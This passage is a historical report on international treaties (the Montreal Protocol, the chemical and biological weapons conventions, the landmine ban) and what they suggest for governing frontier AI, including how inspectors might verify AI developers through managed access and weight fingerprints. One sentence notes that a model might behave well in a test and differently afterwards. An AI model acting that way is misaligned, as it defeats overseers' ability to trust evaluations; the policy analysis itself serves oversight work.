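On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by mid-1999. Unlike the nuclear accident treaties of 1986, which cost industry almost nothing, the protocol restricted a billion-dollar-a-year product, and it did so before anyone had proved that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. By 1992 the parties had replaced this target with a complete phase-out by 1996, using a procedure that did not require each country to ratify the change.

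### From a hypothesis to a convention without cuts

CFCs are cheap, stable and non-toxic, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, suggested that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation would break them apart and free their chlorine. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom could destroy large numbers of ozone molecules, and a thinner ozone layer would let through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

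American consumers reacted faster than their government. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, and other large brands followed, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of DuPont. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. American consumption of CFCs fell by half, according to Smith (1998). Canada, Sweden and Norway passed similar bans, while the European Community capped its CFC production capacity and cut its use of CFCs in aerosols by 30%.

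These national rules then made an international agreement harder to reach. In treaty talks during the early 1980s, the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a worldwide ban on CFC aerosols, while the European Community wanted a worldwide cap on production capacity. Each side was proposing what it had already done at home, so the other would bear most of the cost. The danger also seemed to be shrinking. The US National Academy of Sciences had predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16%, but by 1983 it had lowered its estimate to 2–4%.

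The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, adopted on 22 March 1985, was a framework convention that required no cuts in CFCs. Its parties promised to cooperate on research and monitoring and to share information. But a separate resolution called for new talks on a CFC protocol, with 1987 as the target date.

### What the ozone hole changed

Two months after the Vienna conference, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. They suspected CFCs, but other scientists proposed natural causes, and no model had predicted the drop. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) describes the British paper as finding that CFCs were to blame, which makes the science sound more settled than it was.

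Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later told the US Senate that most scientists had treated the hole as an anomaly during the talks. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) recalled that existing models predicted no global ozone loss for at least 20 years at then-current emissions. About two weeks after the signing, preliminary results from an Antarctic expedition showed high levels of chlorine in the hole. In March 1988 an international panel concluded that CFCs and halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, were responsible for the hole. It also found that ozone had already declined over North America, Europe and Asia.

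Governments decided to negotiate before they knew about the hole, so it cannot explain that decision. It also does little to explain the 50% figure, which was a compromise between an American proposal for cuts of up to 95% and a European preference for a freeze. But the hole did make the problem much harder to ignore. Maxwell and Briscoe call it a political trigger rather than a scientific one, because a "hole" alarmed the public in a way that a slow decline never had. Benedick had some reason to play this down, since negotiators look better if foresight rather than fear led to their treaty, but the dates support his account of the science.

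In *Ozone and climate*, the sociologist Reiner Grundmann concludes from the ozone case that governments can adopt ambitious goals without scientific consensus. American self-interest helped make up for the lack of consensus in this case. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, argues that the cuts were worth making for the United States even if no other country complied. The National Security Archive's documents show that President Reagan's economic advisers helped win over a divided cabinet.

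European governments resisted longer. Company executives sat on some of their delegations, and Benedick's team came across an official European Community instruction written on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer.

### How the limits work

The protocol originally covered five CFCs and three halons. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1988) limits both production and consumption. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so governments did not have to measure the chemicals escaping from millions of old refrigerators.

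The chemicals do different amounts of damage, so countries multiply the tonnage of each one by its ozone-depleting potential. CFC-11 and CFC-12 have a value of 1, CFC-113 has 0.8 and halon-1301 has 10. A country that used 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 would have a weighted total of 140 tonnes. It could choose which CFC to cut first, as long as the total fell.

The Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to freeze their CFC consumption at 1986 levels from July 1989, then cut it to 80% of those levels from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. Halon consumption only had to be frozen, also at 1986 levels. The protocol could enter into force only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption, which prevented a group of minor users from binding themselves alone. It entered into force on 1 January 1989 and permits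 no reservations.

The Montreal Protocol's trade rules gave countries an economic reason to join. Within a year of entry into force, parties had to stop importing the listed chemicals from countries that had not joined. They were also to draw up a list of products containing those chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban their import from non-parties. From 1993, an industrialised party that exported CFCs to a non-party had to count them as its own consumption. A non-party could avoid the import bans by proving that it obeyed the protocol's limits.

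The Montreal Protocol let a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year delay each cut by ten years, provided it stayed below that level. Many developing countries found this inadequate. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick early in the talks, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." Industrialised countries used more than 80% of the world's CFCs, but consumption elsewhere was growing fast enough to undo their cuts.

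In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' costs of switching. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2019 the fund had reached $4 billion, according to GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*. In the same piece, the political scientist Frank Biermann says it is still unclear whether the money or the trade limits did more. The timing suggests that the threat of trade limits alone was not enough to make China and India join.

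### From half to zero

The protocol's most unusual provision lets the parties tighten limits on chemicals it already covers. They must first seek consensus, but if that failed, the 1987 text allowed a decision by two thirds of the parties present and voting, provided those in favor accounted for at least half of all the parties' consumption of the chemicals. The decision binds even the parties that voted against it and normally takes effect six months after formal notice. A government that objects can avoid it only by leaving the protocol, and would then face the trade limits.

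In 1990 the parties agreed to replace the consumption test with separate majorities of developing and industrialised countries. They have apparently never needed to vote on an adjustment, but the rule may still have helped them reach consensus, because a country that held out knew the others could outvote it.

Suppose an industrialised country had a weighted CFC consumption of 100,000 tonnes in 1986. Its annual limits in tonnes changed as follows.

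| Year | 1987 text | After London, 1990 | After Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80,000 | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| 1995 | 80,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| 1996 | 80,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50,000 | 0 | 0 |

The London schedule, in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), dropped the small cut due in 1993 and set much larger cuts for later years. President George H. W. Bush then announced that the United States would stop producing CFCs by the end of 1995. In Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties adopted the same date for all industrialised countries, with exceptions for essential uses. That adjustment took effect in September 1993, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. A country that had ratified a promise to halve its consumption was now legally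 bound to end it, without another vote in its parliament.

Adding a new chemical is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties have done this several times, expanding the list from eight chemicals to more than 90. In Kigali in 2016 they added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases.

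### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont was the world's largest CFC producer, with about half the American market and a quarter of the world's. In the 1970s it argued that the theory that CFCs destroy ozone was unproven, and warned that CFC-related industries employed 200,000 Americans. It also promised to stop production if credible evidence showed a threat to health. In 1980 it helped found an industry group to fight further regulation, and it soon stopped spending money on substitutes.

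In September 1986, DuPont changed its position and publicly supported a protocol to limit worldwide emissions. It estimated that substitutes could be ready in about five years, given the right incentives. It still saw no immediate danger and wanted a limit on growth rather than deep cuts. In March 1988, three weeks after its chairman had refused to stop making CFCs, the company announced that it would phase them out, as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported.

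DuPont said it was following the science. That explanation is fairly convincing for the 1988 decision, which came within days of the report from a panel that included a DuPont scientist. Three senators had also just reminded the company of its old promise, though it denied that their letter influenced the decision. The explanation is less convincing for the 1986 decision. DuPont's own researchers had calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, but the company stressed in its statement how uncertain the science still was.

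Fear of national rules better explains DuPont's position in 1986. The US Environmental Protection Agency was saying that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up, and DuPont's managers thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless industry acted. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers had already lost 20% of the world market because of the US aerosol ban, while their European rivals carried on selling. An international limit would at least apply to those rivals too.

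Maxwell and Briscoe also emphasise profit. CFCs had become a low-margin commodity, whereas substitutes were expected to sell for five to ten times as much and only a few companies had the expertise to make them. European producers suspected that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough. Smith's figures are evidence against this, since DuPont spent relatively little on developing substitutes until after governments had signed the protocol. But a company would also spend little if it saw no market for a more expensive product until governments restricted the cheap one. DuPont's CFC patents had expired in the 1940s, so the popular theory that it wanted to replace CFCs because its patents were expiring is wrong.

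The threat of American regulation was probably the main reason for DuPont's 1986 shift, and the prospect of selling substitutes made it much easier to accept. DuPont's support mattered because opponents could no longer argue that replacements were impossible. But DuPont did not get everything it wanted. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning instead of waiting for its product, and Congress taxed the extra profits that scarcity brought to CFC producers.

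### The illicit emissions found in 2018

The protocol relies on governments to report their own production and trade, and by 2010 reported production of CFC-11 was close to zero. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the US atmospheric agency, and colleagues showed in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had fallen only about half as fast since 2012 as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by roughly 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, which meant that somebody was making CFC-11 again.

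The researchers narrowed down the source in stages. Concentrations in the northern hemisphere had risen relative to the southern, so the new emissions came from the north. In Hawaii, air with extra CFC-11 also carried other pollutants typical of eastern Asia. A second team, led by Matthew Rigby, used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, where CFC-11 levels spiked whenever the wind blew from certain directions. They traced at least 40–60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces, by running weather models backwards. Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam manufacturers, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better.

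China increased inspections and prosecuted some offenders, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. The protocol had no inspectors to find the factories, but the chemical, like debris from an atmospheric nuclear test, could be detected thousands of kilometres away. Even so, nobody noticed for about five years, and scientists never located the source of the rest of the increase because few monitoring stations were close enough. The violation delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. United Nations (2018) expected recovery by around the middle of the century.

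### A framework convention on AI

Two governments asked the UN in September 2026 to consider a similar route for AI. On 22 September, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called a common legal framework long overdue and wanted faster work on an international AI convention, according to Haberler's *Cumhurbaşkanı Erdoğan'dan BM Genel Kurulu'nda yapay zeka çağrısı* (2026). Four days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested exploring a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* reports that he thought it was too late to halt development, but wanted testing before deployment and limits on what autonomous systems may do.

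CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* adds that Balakrishnan would start with scientific cooperation, comparable testing methods and quick reporting of serious incidents. This resembles the Vienna Convention, which gave governments shared research before they could agree on cuts.

The closest match is the number of producers, since fewer than half a dozen companies dominated CFC production and a similarly small group trains most frontier AI. But the largest CFC producer's home government was pushing for the ozone treaty in 1987, whereas the American government opposes an AI treaty in 2026. Akıllı (2026), in *Kürsüden Sözleşmeye*, notes that neither the United States nor China joined the September declaration, led by Finland and Norway, that raised the possibility of an international verification body. Trade limits would also be hard to copy without those two countries.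 Members of the ozone treaty could threaten to cut off outsiders because they included the main suppliers, but members of an AI treaty without the United States would be threatening the country they depend on.

Measurement is harder for AI. Negotiators could weight chips by performance, as the protocol weights chemicals by how much they damage the ozone layer, but monitoring stations in other countries cannot detect a secret training run by sampling the air, as they can with chemical emissions.

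A substitute is the condition most clearly missing for frontier AI. Refrigerator makers needed a chemical that cooled, but it didn't have to be a CFC, and it was a small part of a refrigerator's price. But the abilities that make a frontier model valuable, such as writing software and working unsupervised for long periods, are largely the ones that make it dangerous. Narrower or more tightly controlled models could replace frontier models for some purposes. If safety methods improved enough, a company that was good at them might profit from rules requiring them and then lobby for a treaty, as DuPont did.

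Binding adjustment would be especially useful for AI because any technical threshold will soon be out of date, but the voting rule would be difficult to settle. If negotiators copied the 1987 rule and measured each country's share by compute, no change could pass without the United States, which probably has well over half of the total. Under the later rule, other industrialised countries could outvote the United States. The US Senate unanimously approved the original protocol, including its adjustment clause, but at the time the US government wanted the limits to get stricter.

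Countries could start with a framework convention without settling any of this. The Vienna Convention led to an agreement on cuts within 30 months, partly because governments had set a date for negotiating them. Balakrishnan asked countries only to explore a convention, and Erdoğan asked them to speed up work on one.

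## The ban on chemical weapons (1899–1997)

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them. International inspectors check private chemical plants under the convention, whereas the ozone treaty relies on governments to report what their factories produce. Governments took almost a century to agree to these terms. In 1926 the American chemical industry helped to block a much weaker treaty that would not have restricted production at all.

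### Banning use but not possession

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, states promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres, in Belgium, opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. Germany argued that a cylinder was not a projectile. This was a weak argument because the Hague rules also banned poison in general. Both sides were soon firing gas in shells anyway. NTI's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a history from an American arms control group, attributes more than 100,000 deaths and over a million casualties in the war to gas.

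After the war, the military officers who advised the League of Nations opposed limits on gas production. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, recounts that they thought gas was no crueller than some other weapons when used only against soldiers, and that peacetime limits on making it would not stop anyone from using it in a war. The French delegate René Viviani pointed out that gas would be even harder to control than guns because many of the chemicals used to make it had ordinary commercial uses.

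At a 1925 conference on the arms trade in Geneva, the United States proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. Countries without a chemical industry objected that this would leave them at the mercy of countries that had one. The delegates instead wrote a one-page protocol against using gas in war and, at Poland's suggestion, added bacteriological weapons. They signed it on 17 June.

The Geneva Protocol let armies keep making and storing gas. Each party promised only the other parties that it would not use gas, and many, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, reserved the right to retaliate with it. The protocol was therefore mainly a ban on using gas first.

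The major powers did not use gas against each other on the battlefields of the Second World War. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, argue that fear of reprisal restrains armies in wartime much more than fear of condemnation does. This fits the cases of Italy and Japan, which used gas against opponents that could not retaliate in kind. Italy, a party to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, used it in Ethiopia, and Japan, which had not ratified the protocol, used it in China.

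### The American campaign against the protocol

The United States had started the talks that led to the Geneva Protocol, but it did not ratify it until 1975. In 1922 the Senate had approved a very similar ban, negotiated at the Washington naval conference, by 72 votes to none. That treaty never took effect because France disliked its rules on submarines. The Senate had voted on that treaty only seven weeks after it was signed. It did not debate the Geneva Protocol until December 1926, 18 months after the signing, and the protocol's opponents used the time to organise.

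The army's Chemical Warfare Service, which was fighting to survive in peacetime, campaigned against the protocol with the chemical industry and veterans' groups. In August 1926 the American Chemical Society, which had hundreds of members who had served in the wartime gas service, resolved that the ban endangered national security and would replace a humane weapon with butchery. In *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, the biologist Matthew Meselson describes a large lobby, the National Association for Chemical Defense, that opponents formed to stop ratification. Supporters had no comparable organization. Opponents in the Senate cited wartime figures showing that gas killed a smaller share of its casualties than explosives did, and supporters were unprepared to challenge them. The debate ended without a vote on the protocol.

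The army service had more at stake than the companies, since the protocol would not have restricted manufacturing. But the two had worked closely together since the war, and both wanted public support for chemical research. The political mood also helped the lobby. Meselson quotes an American diplomat who blamed the country's retreat into isolationism, and President Coolidge did little to promote the treaty. Opponents needed only a third of the senators to block it.

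### Why the Geneva talks ended in 1992

Serious work on banning the weapons themselves began in Geneva in the late 1960s, in the body now called the Conference on Disarmament. It had about 40 members by the 1980s and decided by consensus. According to *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), negotiators lacked determination until 1980, when the conference set up a special committee. From 1984 the committee worked on a single draft, which diplomats called the "rolling text".

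The main obstacle was inspection. In 1984 the United States proposed short-notice inspections that no country could refuse, and the Soviet Union rejected them as too intrusive. The Soviet position changed quickly under Mikhail Gorbachev. In March 1987 the Soviet Union admitted for the first time that it had chemical weapons, and in August it agreed that countries could not refuse inspections. A British proposal had made this easier by letting the inspected country suggest alternatives to full access, such as taking samples around a building. That October the Soviet Union showed its weapons to 50 journalists and diplomats from 51 countries at its Shikhany base.

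Once the Soviet Union had agreed, the United States had to consider allowing foreign inspectors into its own secret sites. In July 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan proposed giving the inspected country more time and more control over access. President George H. W. Bush had already dropped two other American demands that May, the right to keep a small stock until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined and the right to retaliate with them. In March 1992 Australia submitted a complete draft to speed up the talks. The conference agreed on a final text in September.

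The Iran–Iraq war had shown the need for a stronger treaty. Both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol, yet Iraq used gas against Iranian troops for years and in 1988 killed thousands of Kurds with it in Halabja. The U.S. Department of State's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous* notes that President Reagan called for an international conference in response, and 149 states met in Paris in January 1989. They condemned the use of chemical weapons but did not name Iraq. The organisers had agreed beforehand not to accuse any country, so that all the important states would attend.

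The end of the Cold War probably did more than the Iran–Iraq War to make agreement on inspections possible, though the war gave governments a reason to use the opportunity. The Soviet Union had accepted inspections for its own reasons before the attack on Halabja, and negotiators needed another four years after the fighting stopped to finish the text.

### Canberra and the trial inspections

Governments also needed the chemical industry's support, because inspectors would have to enter its factories. The main American manufacturers' association backed a convention in October 1987. Bernauer calls the industry's support a hard choice, since inspections would cost money and might expose trade secrets. But the industry was embarrassed that private sales had helped countries such as Iraq and Libya pursue chemical weapons, and a treaty could head off stricter export controls. Civilian companies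 also had little to gain from keeping the weapons legal.

In September 1989 Australia brought companies and 66 governments together in Canberra. It had planned a meeting on export controls but changed the theme after developing countries objected that such controls would deny them technology. Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40* describes the technical problems that had held up negotiations on a ban, including how to separate weapons-relevant chemicals from those in legitimate industrial use. Representatives of 95% of the world's chemical producers promised to help achieve a global ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. They also set up a forum in Geneva to advise the negotiators.

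Governments were already testing how inspections would work, and by the end of 1989, 18 countries had reported results, mostly from plants that made or used possible weapon ingredients. The trial inspections showed that when one factory made many products, inspectors would struggle to define which part of the site to inspect. They also suggested that checking a plant's records could reduce the need for samples. In a West German trial, inspectors needed only a few hours to establish with high certainty that a plant was doing nothing forbidden.

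Britain tried surprise inspections at military sites, including ammunition depots. The minister William Waldegrave told parliament that, as far as he knew, Britain was the first country to do so (Hansard, 1989). These exercises probably helped as much as the pledge in Canberra, because companies and defence ministries could find out what an inspection would reveal before they had to accept one.

### A ban defined by purpose

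Under the convention, any toxic chemical, or ingredient for making one, counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Chlorine is therefore legal for cleaning water but not for use in a bomb. The definition also covers poisons not yet invented. Police may use tear gas, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare.

Inspectors cannot see what a chemical is intended for, so the convention adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and a rule for large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. The amounts below are per site per year. A few especially toxic chemicals on Schedule 2 have lower thresholds.

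| | Example | Civilian use | Declare above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | sarin, a nerve agent | almost none | 100 grams | any declared site |
| Schedule 2 | thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | inks and dyes | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | phosgene | plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | many | many | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

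Each government has to find the relevant companies and declare them. Australia has surveyed more than 3,000 companies and organisations since 1995 and found about 150 relevant ones, according to Chemistry in Australia's *Closing Pandora's box*. Some were not chemical companies in the usual sense. *Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in Australia*, from the country's foreign ministry (DFAT), mentions foam and fabric makers that used flame retardants containing Schedule 2 chemicals.

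The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, sends inspectors to some of the declared plants. They compare the company's records with its government's declaration, tour the plant and sometimes take samples. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 of these inspections a year.

Routine visits cannot find a secret factory, so any party can also request a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory. The accused country cannot refuse, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. By the mid-2020s, no state had requested a challenge inspection. A request is a public accusation, and if inspectors found nothing, a guilty country could claim that they had cleared it.

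### How managed access protects secrets

In a challenge inspection, the inspected country must let the team in but can negotiate what the inspectors see. The convention calls this managed access. The country may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask inspectors to choose a few rooms at random instead of entering all of them, and may limit the analysis of a sample to whether it contains a relevant chemical. If the country withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying.

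If inspectors suspect that a medicine factory is making nerve agent, the company can cover its temperature and pressure dials, and the inspectors can still test the waste. The OPCW's analysing equipment can run in a mode that displays only matches with known weapons chemicals, so the inspectors need not learn the recipe for the medicine.

A guilty country can use the same protections. It also has up to five days after first hearing of a challenge before it must let inspectors into the site, although chemical traces are hard to remove completely in that time. National laws can weaken inspections further. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country.

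### Declared stocks and hidden ones

Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. The OPCW verified that all of it was destroyed, and the United States finished last, in July 2023. The convention has 193 states parties, and Israel, Egypt and North Korea are among the few countries outside it. But it has been much less effective against weapons that governments did not declare.

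Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes. The OPCW has verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared (OPCW, 2026). A separate report (OPCW, 2026) lists 26 problems that inspectors had raised with the declaration since 2014, of which Syria had resolved only seven. International investigators repeatedly concluded that government forces had used sarin and chlorine, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. Russia protected Syria in the Security Council, and the OPCW's main penalty was to suspend Syria's voting rights in 2021.

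The inspectors had known for a decade that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but they could not make President Bashar al-Assad show them the rest. That changed only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024. The new government opened sites to inspectors, who found dozens of undeclared weapons, as Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported in May. Assad's government had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW suspects there were about 100 more, according to Newsday (2026). Syria regained its vote in July, and 42 munitions were gone by the end of August, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

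Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stock of about 40,000 tonnes in September 2017. Less than six months later, someone used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. The British government blames Russian operatives for the attack. It also accuses Russia of poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Russian forces of using riot control agents in Ukraine. In November 2026 it endorsed a Ukrainian investigation and asked the OPCW to identify those responsible, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

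Russia calls the accusations baseless and says Ukraine is the one using toxic chemicals (TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*). The OPCW has confirmed a toxic substance in samples from the front, but that does not show who used it. On 24 November, Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, receiving 46 votes to Poland's 117 and Estonia's 111. It is still a party to the convention (UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*).

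### The biological convention without inspectors

Negotiators separated biological weapons from chemical ones around 1970 because biological weapons were easier to ban. Armies considered germs too unpredictable for the battlefield, and President Richard Nixon had renounced the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, making and storing these weapons but has no inspectors.

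The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Wasil and colleagues write that the programme employed more than 50,000 people and came to light only after scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. They blame the treaty's lack of verification. Inspections would have made cheating riskier, but they would have been harder than at chemical plants because the same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a country can destroy its stock and regrow it from a small vial.

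From 1991, experts studied ways to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, and in 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would provide for declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected violations. The chairman offered a compromise text in 2001, but on 25 July the United States rejected it and refused to negotiate further on that basis. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, argued that a cheat could still hide major work in places it did not have to declare. The American government also feared that the protocol would put its biodefence programme and companies' secrets at risk.

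The American drug industry had opposed routine visits, partly because they could expose trade secrets. A chemical sample may reveal what a plant makes, but a swab from a biotechnology plant could pick up the engineered organism itself, which a rival could grow. Companies also feared that a false suspicion would ruin their reputations. Negotiators had already weakened the visits to address these concerns, which made cheating easier and Mahley's criticism more persuasive. The industry's opposition was probably not decisive by itself, because the new administration of George W. Bush was sceptical of arms control treaties in general.

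The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors in 2026. Its members are supposed to report each year on their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but many do not. In 2022 they set up a working group on verification and six other subjects. The group decides by consensus, and in December 2024 it could not agree even on a scientific advisory body and a scheme for technical cooperation. In September 2025 President Trump promised to lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. The next review conference is due by 2027.

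### Inspecting AI developers

Inspecting frontier AI developers would raise the same conflict over secrets, which also hurt the 1946 atomic talks. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors might need access to code and data centres, but accept that governments may have good reason to protect model weights and some training methods.

Counting compute would not show what a model can do or how well the company controls it. Inspectors checking a limit on dangerous capabilities would have to test the model, preferably without the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests. Checking a rule on training would require records of each training run and some way to confirm that none was missing. Inspectors checking a rule on security would need to know who can copy the weights and to read logs of what the company's AI agents have done.

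Managed access could protect the weights fairly well, because inspectors would not need a copy. They could send questions to a model running on the company's computers and see only the answers, much as chemical inspectors can test a plant's waste without reading its dials. The company would also have to prove that the model being tested was not a safer substitute. It could give inspectors a digital fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from the weights that changes if anyone alters them. Inspectors could later compare it with the fingerprint of the model that customers use, provided they could trust the computers that calculated both.

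Training methods are harder to protect. Records detailed enough to show that a company followed the rules might also show a competitor how to build a better model, and an inspector could remember a useful idea and share it. A computer program could read the records instead and report only whether a training run had broken a limit, much like the OPCW equipment that displays only weapons chemicals. But chemists have a list of molecules to look for and instruments that identify them reliably. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that AI has no equivalent of the physical measurements that arms inspectors use. Methods for examining a model's inner workings do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

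For now, managed access is therefore better suited to checking specific claims, such as which model a company tested or who can copy its weights, than to certifying that a model is safe. Unlike a barrel of chemicals, a model might also behave well in a test and differently afterwards.

Governments would also have more to lose from inspections than they did in 1992, because stolen model weights could give a rival state the capability the treaty was meant to limit, while a stolen chemical process costs a company money. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country reject individual inspectors in advance, so an AI treaty could let the United States and China keep out each other's nationals. Even then, a company could move forbidden work into military projects, which the treaty would probably not cover.

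Developers and governments could start trial inspections without waiting for a treaty. Anthropic has already committed to admitting outside evaluators. The evaluators could record what they had to see to answer each question, what the company withheld, and whether another kind of evidence would have been enough.

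## Landmines and autonomous weapons: leaving a consensus forum or staying in it

On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 states signed a treaty in Ottawa that bans anti-personnel mines, 14 months after Canada proposed it. The United States, Russia and China did not sign. The chemical weapons negotiators had spent more than a decade keeping the major powers involved, but Canada and its partners went ahead without them. Governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons have so far stayed in the forum that Canada left, where any state can block a decision. In November 2026 they got two more years of talks.

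### The weak protocol of 1996

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or touches a tripwire, and it can lie in the ground for decades after a war. In the mid-1990s the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, estimated that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month. Most were civilians in countries such as Cambodia, Angola and Afghanistan.

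The existing forum was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its original mine rules barely applied to civil wars, where armies and rebels were laying most of the mines.

Governments finished revising those rules in Geneva on 3 May 1996. The new protocol covered civil wars and required mines to contain enough metal for a detector to find. Most mines scattered from aircraft or artillery had to destroy themselves within 30 days, but the protocol allowed up to 10% to fail. An army could still lay long-lived mines by hand if it fenced and guarded the area, and governments could delay some of the changes for nine years. About 40 governments already wanted a complete ban, but they could not overcome opposition from Russia, China, India and Pakistan.

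Canada invited the governments that favoured a ban to a meeting in Ottawa that October. On the last day its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked them to come back before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. He had warned few of the delegations, and some of Canada's allies were angry. The United States preferred the Conference on Disarmament, the consensus body that had written the chemical weapons ban. Its members could not agree in 1997 even to open talks on mines.

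### Three weeks in Oslo

Austria wrote a first draft, and the sponsors discussed it at meetings in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels before the final negotiation in Oslo. They let a government take full part in Oslo only if it had endorsed a declaration in favour of a complete ban, while others could come as observers. About 90 countries attended as full participants from 1 September 1997, and two thirds of them could adopt a text.

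The United States joined in August, late in the process, and asked for large changes, along with tighter verification:

- an exception for mines in South Korea, where they were part of the defence against a North Korean invasion
- permission to keep the anti-personnel mines that it packed together with anti-tank mines to stop soldiers from removing them
- a delay of nine years before some of the duties applied
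- a right for any country to withdraw if it came under attack

Under consensus, the United States could have held up the treaty until it got most of its demands. In Oslo, where a two-thirds majority could adopt the treaty, it had to find votes for them instead. It asked for a day's delay to look for support and gave up on 17 September. The conference adopted the treaty the next day without a vote, so the two-thirds rule mattered mainly because it prevented any single country from blocking the treaty.

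The final text has no exception for Korea and permits no reservations. Its withdrawal rule is the reverse of what the Americans wanted, since a party that is at war when its six months' notice runs out must stay in the treaty until the war ends.

The Mine Ban Treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999, after 40 ratifications. Each party must destroy its stockpile within four years and clear its minefields within ten, although it can ask for more time to clear them. The treaty has no inspectorate. Governments report on their own compliance every year, and campaigners publish a separate annual survey, *Landmine Monitor*.

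### Stockpiles, trade and casualties

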